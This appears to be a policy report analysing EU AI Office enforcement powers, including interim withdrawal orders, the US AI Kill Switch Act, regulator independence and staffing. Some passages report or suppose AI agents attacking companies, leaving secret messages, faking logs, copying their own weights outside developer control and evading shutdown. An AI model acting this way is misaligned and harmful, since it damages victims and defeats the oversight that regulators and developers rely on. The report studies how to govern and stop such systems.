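Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows interim measures, which are temporary orders, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding, meaning that on first look at the evidence, the provider appears to have broken the Act. It does not have to complete an investigation first.

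Article 5(3) names only one measure, which is preventing a model from being made available on the market. The word "including" precedes it, so the Commission could probably also order something milder, such as switching off a model's ability to run code. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on the market. The final text does not confirm this explicitly, but the power probably does cover them, because a provider that runs a model on its own servers is still supplying it to customers every day.

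The emergency power is in some ways narrower than the ordinary one. Under Article 93 in the European Commission's text, the Commission can request a withdrawal wherever "necessary and appropriate", without showing urgency or a breach. If a provider followed every rule and its model was still dangerous, only Article 93 would apply. The same is probably true of many older models until their August 2027 deadline, because it is hard to see which duties their providers could have breached before then. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models the office can currently enforce against and to document their reasoning.

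The Commission can use Article 5(3) only before it opens proceedings. Uuk called this an arbitrary constraint, since investigations of complex models are long and a serious risk could appear partway through. If the Commission opens the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg has reported, it would arguably lose the emergency power over the conduct in those cases, though it would still have Article 93.

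### Does the AI Act allow it?

The power is in an implementing regulation, a type of EU law in which the Commission fills in the details of an act that the Parliament and Council have passed. The Commission cites two provisions of the AI Act as its legal basis. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out arrangements and conditions for evaluating models, and Article 101(6) requires it to set out arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to take a model off the market is not an evaluation, and it is hard to see as a safeguard for the provider. Neither the regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, nor the article that defines its scope mentions interim measures.

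CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, objected to Article 5(3) while the regulation was still a draft. It argued that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements, and that EU law grants such powers only over AI systems, not models. It wanted the Commission to delete the article, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give providers a right to be heard. The Commission did accept some criticism of the draft. The draft allowed at least 14 days for replying to preliminary findings, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), and the final version allows 21. But the Commission kept Article 5(3) without the changes CCIA Europe wanted, and no court has ruled on the power.

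The EU's two main laws on digital platforms strengthen the objection, although CCIA Europe did not rely on them. Both provide for interim measures in the statute itself. The relevant articles are in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* for the Digital Services Act and Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* for the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest "gatekeeper" platforms.

| | Models: interim measures | Models: ordinary withdrawal | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
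|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the power stands | Implementing regulation | AI Act, Article 93 | The Act, Article 70 | The Act, Article 24 |
| Risk required | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests | None specified | Serious damage to users | Serious and irreparable damage to users |
| Breach required | Prima facie | None specified | Prima facie | Prima facie |
| When available | Before proceedings open | Before or during proceedings | During proceedings | During proceedings |
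| Duration | No limit stated | No limit stated | Fixed period, renewable | Fixed period, renewable |

When the Parliament and Council wanted the Commission to have emergency powers over platforms, they wrote them into the law and limited how long an order could last. They also amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission adopted its regulation, giving the AI Office explicit power to block AI systems but adding no interim measures for models. This comparison is an inference from the texts, but a provider's lawyers would probably draw it.

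The Commission's best reply is that it can already have a model withdrawn under Article 93. On that view, Article 5(3) only sets conditions for using an existing power urgently. But Article 5(3) does not refer to Article 93. Uuk defends the power on other grounds, arguing that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who depend on it, and that EU law allows precautionary action. Those are good reasons for the Commission to have the power, but they do not show that the AI Act grants it.

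The penalties also have a gap. Article 101 in the European Commission's text allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but does not list interim orders. A provider that defied an interim order might be liable only for the underlying breach.

The Commission could avoid much of this trouble by using Article 93 in emergencies too. Article 94, in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives model providers the procedural rights in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on product checks. A company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Providers therefore already have much of the right to be heard that CCIA Europe asked for. The Commission can also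 request a withdrawal quickly without relying on Article 5(3), so losing that provision in court would matter less than it might seem.

### From warning to order

The law sets few deadlines for the ordinary route, so any timeline needs some assumptions. Suppose the scientific panel issues an alert about a model with systemic risk, and the AI Office tests the model before the Commission asks for its withdrawal:

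| Step | Legal time limit | Working days in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Office decides whether to act on the alert | Two weeks at most | 10 |
| Office consults the AI Board and the Commission requests access | None | 5 |
| Provider gives access | Set case by case | 5 |
| Office evaluates the model | None | 20 |
| Provider responds to the planned withdrawal | At least 10 working days | 10 |
| Provider withdraws the model | Set case by case | 5 |
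| Total | | 55 |

The 20 days for testing are based on the Code of Practice. The total is 11 weeks if the office never sends the alert back with questions and the provider meets every deadline. An alert on 1 March 2027 would then lead to a withdrawal around 17 May, ignoring public holidays.

The Commission can go faster if it already has good evidence, because it can skip the alert and the evaluation. The only fixed delay is then the 10 working days for the provider's response. With a day or two for the provider to comply, the process takes a little over two weeks.

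No minimum period applies on the urgent route. The Commission still has to gather enough evidence for a prima facie finding and write a decision that states its exact grounds. If those steps took three working days and the provider had one day to comply, the model could be off the market in four days.

Suppose that an AI agent attacks other companies for four days. Its developer notices on the third day and reports to the AI Office on the fifth. Even an order that took only four days would take effect on the ninth day at the earliest, well after the attack had ended. The ordinary route with an evaluation would take until the third month. In practice, the longest delay can be the time before anyone tells the regulator. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack became public.

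Only the people running the machines can reliably stop an attack while it is happening. A market order is better suited to preventing the next attack, or to delaying a release when testing has produced alarming results.

### What a market order cannot reach

A provider that has published a model's weights cannot recall them as a manufacturer recalls a car, because it has no way to retrieve the copies. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, pointed out that a model under an open licence may be running in thousands of places across the EU while its original provider no longer hosts it. BSA was objecting to the Commission's demands for access to hosting infrastructure, but the point also applies to recall. CCIA Europe likewise warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. An order could still remove the official download page and slow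 the spread of new copies, but it would not stop someone who already had the weights from using them for hacking.

A developer's internal use of its own models is also largely beyond the Commission's reach. The July attacks came from models under test, and the agents did not reach their victims through the EU market. Because the list of interim measures is open-ended, the Commission might try to order a company to stop a dangerous test. The company would invoke the exemption for research and testing, and the Commission would have to win the disputes over both the exemption and its legal basis.

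Borders also limit an office's power to stop a model. A provider could comply with an EU order by blocking European users and keep selling the model everywhere else. A criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Europe. If a model had copied its own weights to a server outside its developer's control, an order to the developer would not remove that copy.

The AI Office can also act against products that a model provider builds on its own model. It has the same corrective powers over them that national authorities have over other products. Under EU product rules, these include keeping a product off the market, recalling it immediately and making it inoperable. The office must notify the national authority concerned before it restricts or withdraws an AI system. This power is in the AI Act itself, so the objection to Article 5(3) does not apply. But it covers only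 the finished system. If the office blocked ChatGPT, an unrelated company could keep using the same OpenAI model in its own product.

### Who else can order a shutdown, and who wants to?

Few governments have a comparable power in force. China can suspend a public chatbot, and South Korea can order a company to stop a breach. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not provide for emergency shutdowns, though California's agencies have proposed them.

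In the US Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They had been working on it before the Hugging Face attack became public, as the posted draft is dated 13 July (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

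The bill would apply to AI companies with revenue of at least $500 million and would require them to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026). Penalties would reach $20 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. That is 20 times the maximum for a first violation of the state laws.

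FindLaw lists several grounds for an order: a system is trying to hide its true capabilities, is trying to evade a shutdown, or has caused at least 10 deaths or more than $100 million of damage. The thresholds for deaths and damage are far below those in the state laws, but the Hugging Face attack did too little harm to meet them. The agents left secret messages and faked their logs, but it is debatable whether this counts as hiding their capabilities.

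As its sponsors describe it, the bill covers the AI system and not just its sale, so an order could probably apply to a model kept inside the developer's company. That would fill the largest gap in the EU's powers. The bill also requires a working off switch, so that the developer can carry out an order. But no developer can switch off copies of a model on other people's computers, so the bill, read literally, would make it very hard to publish the weights of the most powerful models.

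Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI kill switch bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by late November.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would have governments step in even earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed giving government the power to block risky training and making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a small competitor could, although it would have to obey them too.

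Blocking training avoids the problem of recall, because a model that does not exist yet has no weights to download or steal. But nobody can test such a model, so officials would have to judge its danger from the planned compute, the behaviour of earlier models and the developer's security. The EU already has part of what such a system would need, since providers must notify the Commission of models that will cross the systemic-risk threshold. But the AI Act does not expressly let the Commission stop the training run.

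### Acting too soon or too late

An office that waits for proof may act after the damage, while one that acts on a first impression may take away a harmless product that many people depend on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity under the American bill, and CCIA Europe makes a similar point about the many applications built on a single model. A rough way to compare the two errors is to suspend a model when:

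p × s × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model is as dangerous as the office fears, H is the harm it would then cause, s is the share of that harm an order would prevent, and C is the cost of the suspension to the provider and its customers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a week's suspension costs €50 million, the feared harm is €1 billion, and an order would prevent 80% of that harm. Suspension then makes sense if the probability of the harm exceeds about 6%, so a first-look finding can be enough when the danger is large. But if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, an order might prevent only 4% of the harm, or €40 million. Suspension would then cost more than it saved, even if the office were certain the harm would occur.

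A longer suspension also costs more. At €50 million a week, a 16-week suspension would cost €800 million, as much as the harm the order could prevent in the first case. So a low standard of proof is easier to defend for a two-week suspension than for a four-month one.

Political misuse is harder to put into a formula. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the American switch. A government could shut down a model because its developer had criticised the president, and cite hidden capabilities that outsiders could not check. Even a private threat to do so might change a company's behaviour. In Europe, political pressure might instead make the Commission hesitate to block an American model that it had good reason to fear. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market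 access* reports that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July.

Some safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse without delaying action much. The Commission must already give exact grounds for an order, and a provider could ask the EU's courts to suspend it while they hear a challenge. BSA wanted an independent hearing officer and a right to an oral hearing in cases that may lead to fines, as in competition law, but the final regulation provides for neither. A short expiry date would probably help most. If an order lapsed after two or three weeks unless the Commission renewed it with fresh evidence, officials could act early on a serious warning, and a mistake would do much less harm. Platforms already have a similar protection under the Digital Services Act, but Article 5(3) sets no expiry date for an order against a model.

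## How independent are the offices and their experts?

An AI regulator may need to be independent of the companies it supervises, of elected politicians, and of any duty to promote AI. The EU's rules mainly cover the first, by requiring outside experts to be independent of model providers. They don't protect the AI Office from political influence, and they require it to support Europe's AI industry as well as regulate it. No public evidence yet shows that these arrangements have changed a decision about a provider. Such evidence would be hard to find because cases that officials quietly drop leave little record.

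### A regulator in a department that promotes AI

The AI Office is one directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. It has no separate legal existence, so it has no basis for refusing the Commission's instructions. The commissioners have the final say on fines. National governments nominate them, and the European Parliament approves them.

DG CONNECT also funds AI and encourages businesses to use it, and the AI Office does some of this work. The office recently invited European AI providers to present their products to the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network that helps firms adopt new technology, according to a European Commission news item. The office could therefore be helping a European company find customers while questioning it about the risks of its model.

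The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body.

A stand-alone AI agency would have no industry to promote, and it could have a director with a fixed term whom politicians could not dismiss over an unwelcome decision. But EU law makes a powerful agency hard to create. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the Commission can hand to outside bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, assesses new drugs, but the Commission decides whether to authorise them. An AI agency on that model would give independent advice, and the Commission would still decide on fines and withdrawals, although overruling a published opinion would at least be awkward.

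There is also a democratic argument for leaving the office inside the Commission. How much danger to accept from a useful model is partly a political question, which the AI Act leaves to whoever enforces it. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission if it dislikes the result, but it would have much less control over an independent director.

The duty to promote AI is probably the easier problem to fix, because the Commission could move that work to another directorate without setting up an agency.

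### Who should decide in New York?

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument about democratic control in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. It objected that the bill let New York's attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The bill had no metrics or probability thresholds for that decision, so the foundation expected officials to settle nearly every important question without the legislature.

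This criticism concerned the version legislators passed in June 2025. The rewritten law defines catastrophic risk with figures for deaths and damage, which addresses part of the objection. But it also created an office that can add reporting duties by rule, so the executive gained power in a different way.

New York's attorney general is at least an elected official, and the legislature can still amend the law. Leaving more decisions to legislators, as California does, has a drawback. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, and they cannot widen the definition of an incident themselves.

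### Pressure from Washington

Many of the leading model providers are American, and the US government objects strongly to EU penalties on American technology companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and market barriers in response to what it called "discriminatory and harassing" lawsuits, taxes and fines. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that it named European companies that benefit from access to the American market, including Mistral, itself a model provider. The US also imposed travel restrictions on several Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen digital rules. The Commission replied that it applies its rules fairly to all companies.

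In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day President Trump announced a formal trade investigation and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed", according to Associated Press' *Trump says US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US finds discriminatory. A new investigation would take months, but Trump could also revive a dormant investigation into European digital taxes, according to Business Standard's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. Google said it appreciated the administration's engagement. A company that dislikes an EU decision can therefore seek help from Washington as well as from the courts.

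The Commission is especially exposed to this kind of pressure because it also negotiates trade for the EU. If fining an American lab might lead to tariffs on European cars, the commissioners who vote on the fine will know that. A stand-alone agency would not run trade talks, although its staff would also be aware of the tariff risk.

So far the threats have not visibly stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google after months of warnings, and a month later it sent the first requests for information under the AI Act, including to OpenAI and Anthropic. In December it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. But a request for information is a small burden on a provider, and the Commission has yet to fine an American lab or order its model off the market. Its powers to do so are only four months old, so the lack of a fine does not show whether officials are nervous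 about tariffs.

Google's fine was less than 0.3% of its parent company's turnover, which is above €300 billion, while the Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10%. The Commission may have held back because of Washington, or it may have thought the amount proportionate, so the size of the fine doesn't settle the question either.

Politics could also push the Commission towards harsher penalties. In late November, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, described EU leaders as open to a fight with Trump over issues including a digital tax. They might welcome a large fine on an American company. The company could then argue in court that the Commission had punished it for its nationality.

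### What research shows about industry influence

Companies can also influence an office by shaping the rules it enforces. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies or governments can bring about regulatory capture, such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials. They counted 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

Two researchers independently marked every mechanism they found in each article. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. The final count therefore depends a good deal on judgement.

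The results also depend on the choice of articles. Of the 100 articles, 25 had been shared by researchers in a private discussion forum, and 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The most common justification for capture, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles.

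Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their definition is broad and includes companies breaking existing copyright or privacy laws, which may be serious misconduct but doesn't require any influence over the regulator. The study is better evidence of the variety of tactics than of their success. All the articles also predate the AI Office's enforcement powers.

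Some of the study's European examples are still relevant to the office. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and one of its advisers. The study also cites criticism that the Code of Practice became weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional. If that criticism is right, companies gained some influence over enforcement before it began, because the office uses the Code to judge whether signatories comply.

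### The rules for panel members

The AI Office relies on outside experts partly because they may be harder to influence than officials. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI providers and may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their panel work, according to the text of Article 68 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The ban on working for a provider has no cooling-off period. Under the European Commission's call for applications, it applies from the time a candidate applies until the end of the term, so a researcher who left OpenAI a week before applying could qualify. Candidates do have to declare their ties over the past five years, including:

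- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts
- seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies
- research funding, including money that went to their institution
- expert testimony, and posts in which they defended an opinion on AI

They must also declare patents, relevant interests of close relatives, and any current shareholding above €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's field. The stated purpose of the declarations includes public scrutiny, yet the Commission, which publishes the members' declarations on its website, takes technical steps to keep them out of search results.

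A declared interest is not automatically a conflict. Commission staff review the form and can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting or voting on certain opinions. The AI Office also helps run the secretariat that manages conflicts, and under the European Commission's Regulation 2025/454 it can dismiss members who break the independence rules. The office therefore has some control over a panel meant to be able to press it to act.

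### A small pool of experts

The hardest cases are members whose employers test models for developers. At least four of the 60 have worked for such organisations. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Charlotte Stix has worked there on governance. Hjalmar Wijk has been a researcher at METR, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models' safeguards.

An agreement to test a model is normally between the developer and the testing organisation. Under Regulation 2025/454, the criterion is whether the expert personally has a contract with a provider, so on a literal reading the organisation's staff can join the panel. But their employer may need the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, much as an auditor needs a developer's fees.

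These ties are difficult to avoid, because hardly anyone can test a frontier model before release without the developer's permission. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, argued that the panel needs people with experience of such testing. He pointed out that the best experts often have research grants or testing contracts from industry. He thought this acceptable if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He also criticised the national quotas, because small countries such as Malta and Cyprus may have few specialists in advanced AI.

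The panel's membership suggests the pool of experts is small. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. Five, including the chair, come from one centre at the University of Cambridge, three as current members and two as former members.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) took a much stricter view, arguing that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest because it could not manage them. It suggested that experts with industry ties join the Advisory Forum instead. It also warned of a legal risk, citing a March 2024 judgment in which the drug company D&A Pharma successfully challenged a decision over the impartiality of experts. A model provider could try the same argument if the Commission acted on the panel's advice.

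Zenner's answer works fairly well for votes of the whole panel, where four people with ties to developers cannot outvote 56 others. It works less well for tasks done by a rapporteur and two contributors, who may be the only members to read a provider's documents. ICCL's stricter standard makes more sense for those tasks.

Strict conflict rules that exclude members from votes could also protect a provider unintentionally. Unless the panel's rules of procedure remove excluded members from the total, an alert still needs 31 votes, so each exclusion raises the share of remaining members who must support it. That share would be 55% with four members excluded and 62% with ten.

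Providers may also complain of bias against them. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of severe risks from advanced AI (CAIS, 2026). Testing organisations could also gain work if regulators demanded more tests. None of this shows that a member would judge a model unfairly. The European Commission values varied backgrounds, and its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists technical auditing and industry among the members' experience.

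### An adviser on both sides

Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, still appears to sit on the panel. His name was on the list of members when the Commission updated it on 5 November 2026, more than three months after his new job became public. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he supports the office's scientific assessment of models and its work on innovation.

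The panel's rules on outside ties deal mainly with companies, but Abate's tie is to the regulator. Suppose the office examines a model and, on Abate's advice, decides to take no action, and other panel members then propose an alert about it. Abate would have to vote on whether his advice had been wrong. He has only one vote, and his knowledge of the office's work could be useful to the panel, so the simplest solution would be for him to stay on the panel and sit out such cases.

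Under Regulation 2025/454, if the Commission appoints a panel member to carry out an official evaluation, it must consider whether this affects the member's current work for the panel and reassign that work if necessary. The rule does not mention the similar case of a member who becomes the office's adviser.

### The rules for appointed evaluators

An evaluator the European Commission appoints may see a model's source code or weights, so a conflict of interest could matter more there than on the panel. Article 3 of the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, which covers both organisations and individuals, lists factors for the Commission to consider, but most of them do not automatically disqualify an evaluator.

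| | Panel member | Appointed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Current ties | No job with a provider, and no contract that could affect independence | Same basic test; the Commission also considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources |
| Past ties | Declaration covers five years | Commission considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months |
| Earlier work for the Commission | Not a listed factor | Commission considers earlier evaluations |
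| Provider's role | No formal right to object | Can object to the appointment |
| Possible result of a conflict | Exclusion from some work or votes, or dismissal | End of the appointment |

If an evaluation began on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have to consider the evaluator's contracts since 1 March 2026. It could ignore a large contract with the same provider that ended in January 2026, although the words "at least" allow it to look further back. Twelve months is short for a small testing organisation, which may have had only two or three major clients and may hope to work for them again.

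The Commission also has to consider whether it has hired the evaluator before. An organisation that earns much of its income from official evaluations might be tempted to find what the Commission expects. But applying this factor strictly would make experienced evaluators harder to reappoint, which would shrink the pool further.

Article 3 requires evaluators to stay independent only until their appointment ends. The regulation requires an outside lawyer or technical expert who reads the unredacted case file on the provider's behalf to tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Article 3 has no such rule for evaluators, so an evaluator could study one lab's model and join its main rival a month later, subject only to a duty of confidentiality.

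## Do the offices have enough staff, skill and money?

About 72 people work in the two AI Office units that enforce the AI Act. That is probably enough to question every major model provider and test some of their models each year, but not to test every new release. The Commission wants to hire about 40 more people during 2027, if the budget allows. The EU's pay, contracts and hiring rules also put off many of the specialists the office needs.

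### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the size of the office differ mainly because they cover different groups. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. Most of the other 73 work in four units that, judging by their names in the European Commission's *European AI Office*, deal with research, innovation and uses of AI such as healthcare. About half the office therefore has little to do with enforcement.

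The team of 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) is the same safety unit. So is the team of 37 in a Politico report that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises in Greek. In June, Virkkunen gave a figure of more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some people may have left by July, or Virkkunen may have counted staff whom the later figures left out. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two enforcement units together, one fewer than the official's total.

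The 38 and 40 new posts are probably much the same jobs. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving the office more AI systems to supervise. It estimated that this work would take 53 full-time staff, with 15 moved from other tasks and 38 in new posts. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units.

AP reported in July that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people, but these posts were only planned. The Commission intends to recruit during 2027 and may postpone or cancel the hiring. The European Parliament and the Council must first adopt the 2027 budget by the end of this year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*.

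The Commission justified the 38 new posts by the extra work on AI systems, such as chatbots. If the recruits do only that work, the team overseeing models will not grow. But the job advertisement also covers specialists to test models, so some of the recruits may work on those.

The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later it had about 100. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had just over 125 in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. That would have made 160, which it had still not reached by July 2026.

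### Why hiring was slow

The safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months, including while it worked on the Code of Practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. Until then, Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, had filled in. Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy and a doctorate in neuroscience, but no specific background in AI safety.

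That made the lead scientific adviser, who guides the office's testing of models, more important. Kroet reports in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications. The Commission did not fill the post until the summer of 2026, when it appointed Abate.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In 2025 the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. That is good pay for most jobs in Europe, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. EU pay scales are rigid, so managers can do little to close the gap.

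The contracts are short too. A new contract agent gets one year, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six. The legal officer's job in the European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026) starts with nine months of probation. Someone with a permanent job elsewhere would take a real risk by moving to Brussels for this.

The six-year limit is also bad for the office because it loses specialists who have spent years learning about particular providers. A specialist who starts in January 2027 would have to leave by January 2033. If a case took as long to reach preliminary findings as the one against Meta over scam advertisements, that stage alone would take up nearly half of those six years.

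Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test run by the EU's central recruitment office. The process takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. There is also political pressure to balance nationalities. The advertisement for the legal officer post encourages citizens of 14 under-represented countries to apply, although it reserves no posts for them.

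EU institutions can make exceptions for foreigners, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the American economist Fiona Scott Morton withdrew from a senior Commission post after critics, including the French president, objected to the choice of a non-European.

The office has still hired some strong people, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AISI. Keeping such people may be as hard as hiring them. At least two staff members moved to AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a consultant before joining the Commission, told Politico in July 2026 that he had recently left.

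Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* calls talent the EU AI Office's "number one bottleneck". The office competes for it with industry and the rest of the EU administration. The Commission's budget proposal for 2028 to 2034 calls for 2,500 more computing specialists across EU bodies, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

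### How the office compares with other regulators

The most useful comparisons are with AISI, which tests models but doesn't enforce any law, and with the Commission's Digital Services Act team, which enforces a law against some of the same companies. The figures for the Digital Services Act team come from the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026).

| | AI Office | AISI | Digital Services Act team |
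|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, with 72 in the enforcement units (July 2026) | About 250, about 90 of them technical (August 2025) | 270 full-time posts (estimate for 2027) |
| Money | €46.5 million at the start | £100 million at the start | €58.5 million for 2027 |
| Who pays | EU budget | British government | The largest platforms |
| Hiring | EU citizens, with rare exceptions | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles | EU staff rules |

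AISI began with more than twice as much money as the AI Office. It can pay more than the British civil service normally does, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Its technical staff alone outnumbered the AI Office's whole safety unit by more than two to one. AISI also doesn't have to fine providers or defend case files in court, so more of its staff can spend their time on models.

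The American offices have different staffing needs. New York's office cannot test models, so it mainly needs staff who can read developers' reports and write rules. CAISI already has the testing experience that the AI Office lacks.

The platform team has 270 posts for 25 designated services, or about 11 for each. It has more than that per company, because one company can own several services. The AI Office has about seven enforcement staff for each of the ten or so companies that received its safety questions in August, and it also supervises many smaller model providers and now AI systems. But the platform team's cases still take years, so a bigger staff would not necessarily help the AI Office decide quickly.

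### A workload estimate

A rough calculation shows what the 38 people in the safety unit could do in a year. It rests on these assumptions:

- Ten providers have models with systemic risk, and each makes three major releases a year, or 30 in total.
- Two people need three weeks to check a provider's own report on a release (6 staff-weeks).
- Five people need eight weeks for an official evaluation (40 staff-weeks). Half of that is testing, based on the 20 business days in the Code of Practice, and half is preparation and writing up.
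- A formal case against a provider occupies four people from the unit for the whole year.
- Each person works 42 weeks a year and spends half of that time on these tasks. The other half goes on incident reports, guidance, meetings and management.

The staff number, the rough number of providers and the 20 days have a published basis. The rest are guesses. They give:

Capacity = 38 × 42 × 0.5 = 798 staff-weeks

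Work = 6R + 40E + 168C

R is the number of releases whose reports the unit checks, E is the number of official evaluations, and C is the number of formal cases. The 168 is the total in person-weeks for four people working 42 weeks each.

| Plan for the year | Staff-weeks | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Check the report on every release | 180 | 23% |
| Also test one model from each provider | 580 | 73% |
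| Also run two formal cases | 916 | 115% |
| Check and test every release, with no formal cases | 1,380 | 173% |

On these numbers, the unit could test one model from each provider every year. If the Commission opened the two cases it reportedly plans against OpenAI and Anthropic, the unit would have to cut its evaluations from ten to seven.

The result depends heavily on how much staff time each evaluation takes. At 80 staff-weeks each, ten evaluations would use all of the unit's capacity. If staff could spend 70% of their time on these tasks instead of half, capacity would rise to about 1,120 staff-weeks and the third plan would fit.

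If 20 of the 40 planned recruits joined the safety unit, its capacity would rise to 1,218 staff-weeks. But they would arrive throughout 2027 and need time to learn the work, so the unit would not get the full benefit until 2028.

### How many people would be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph's summary, it reasons that the EU's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

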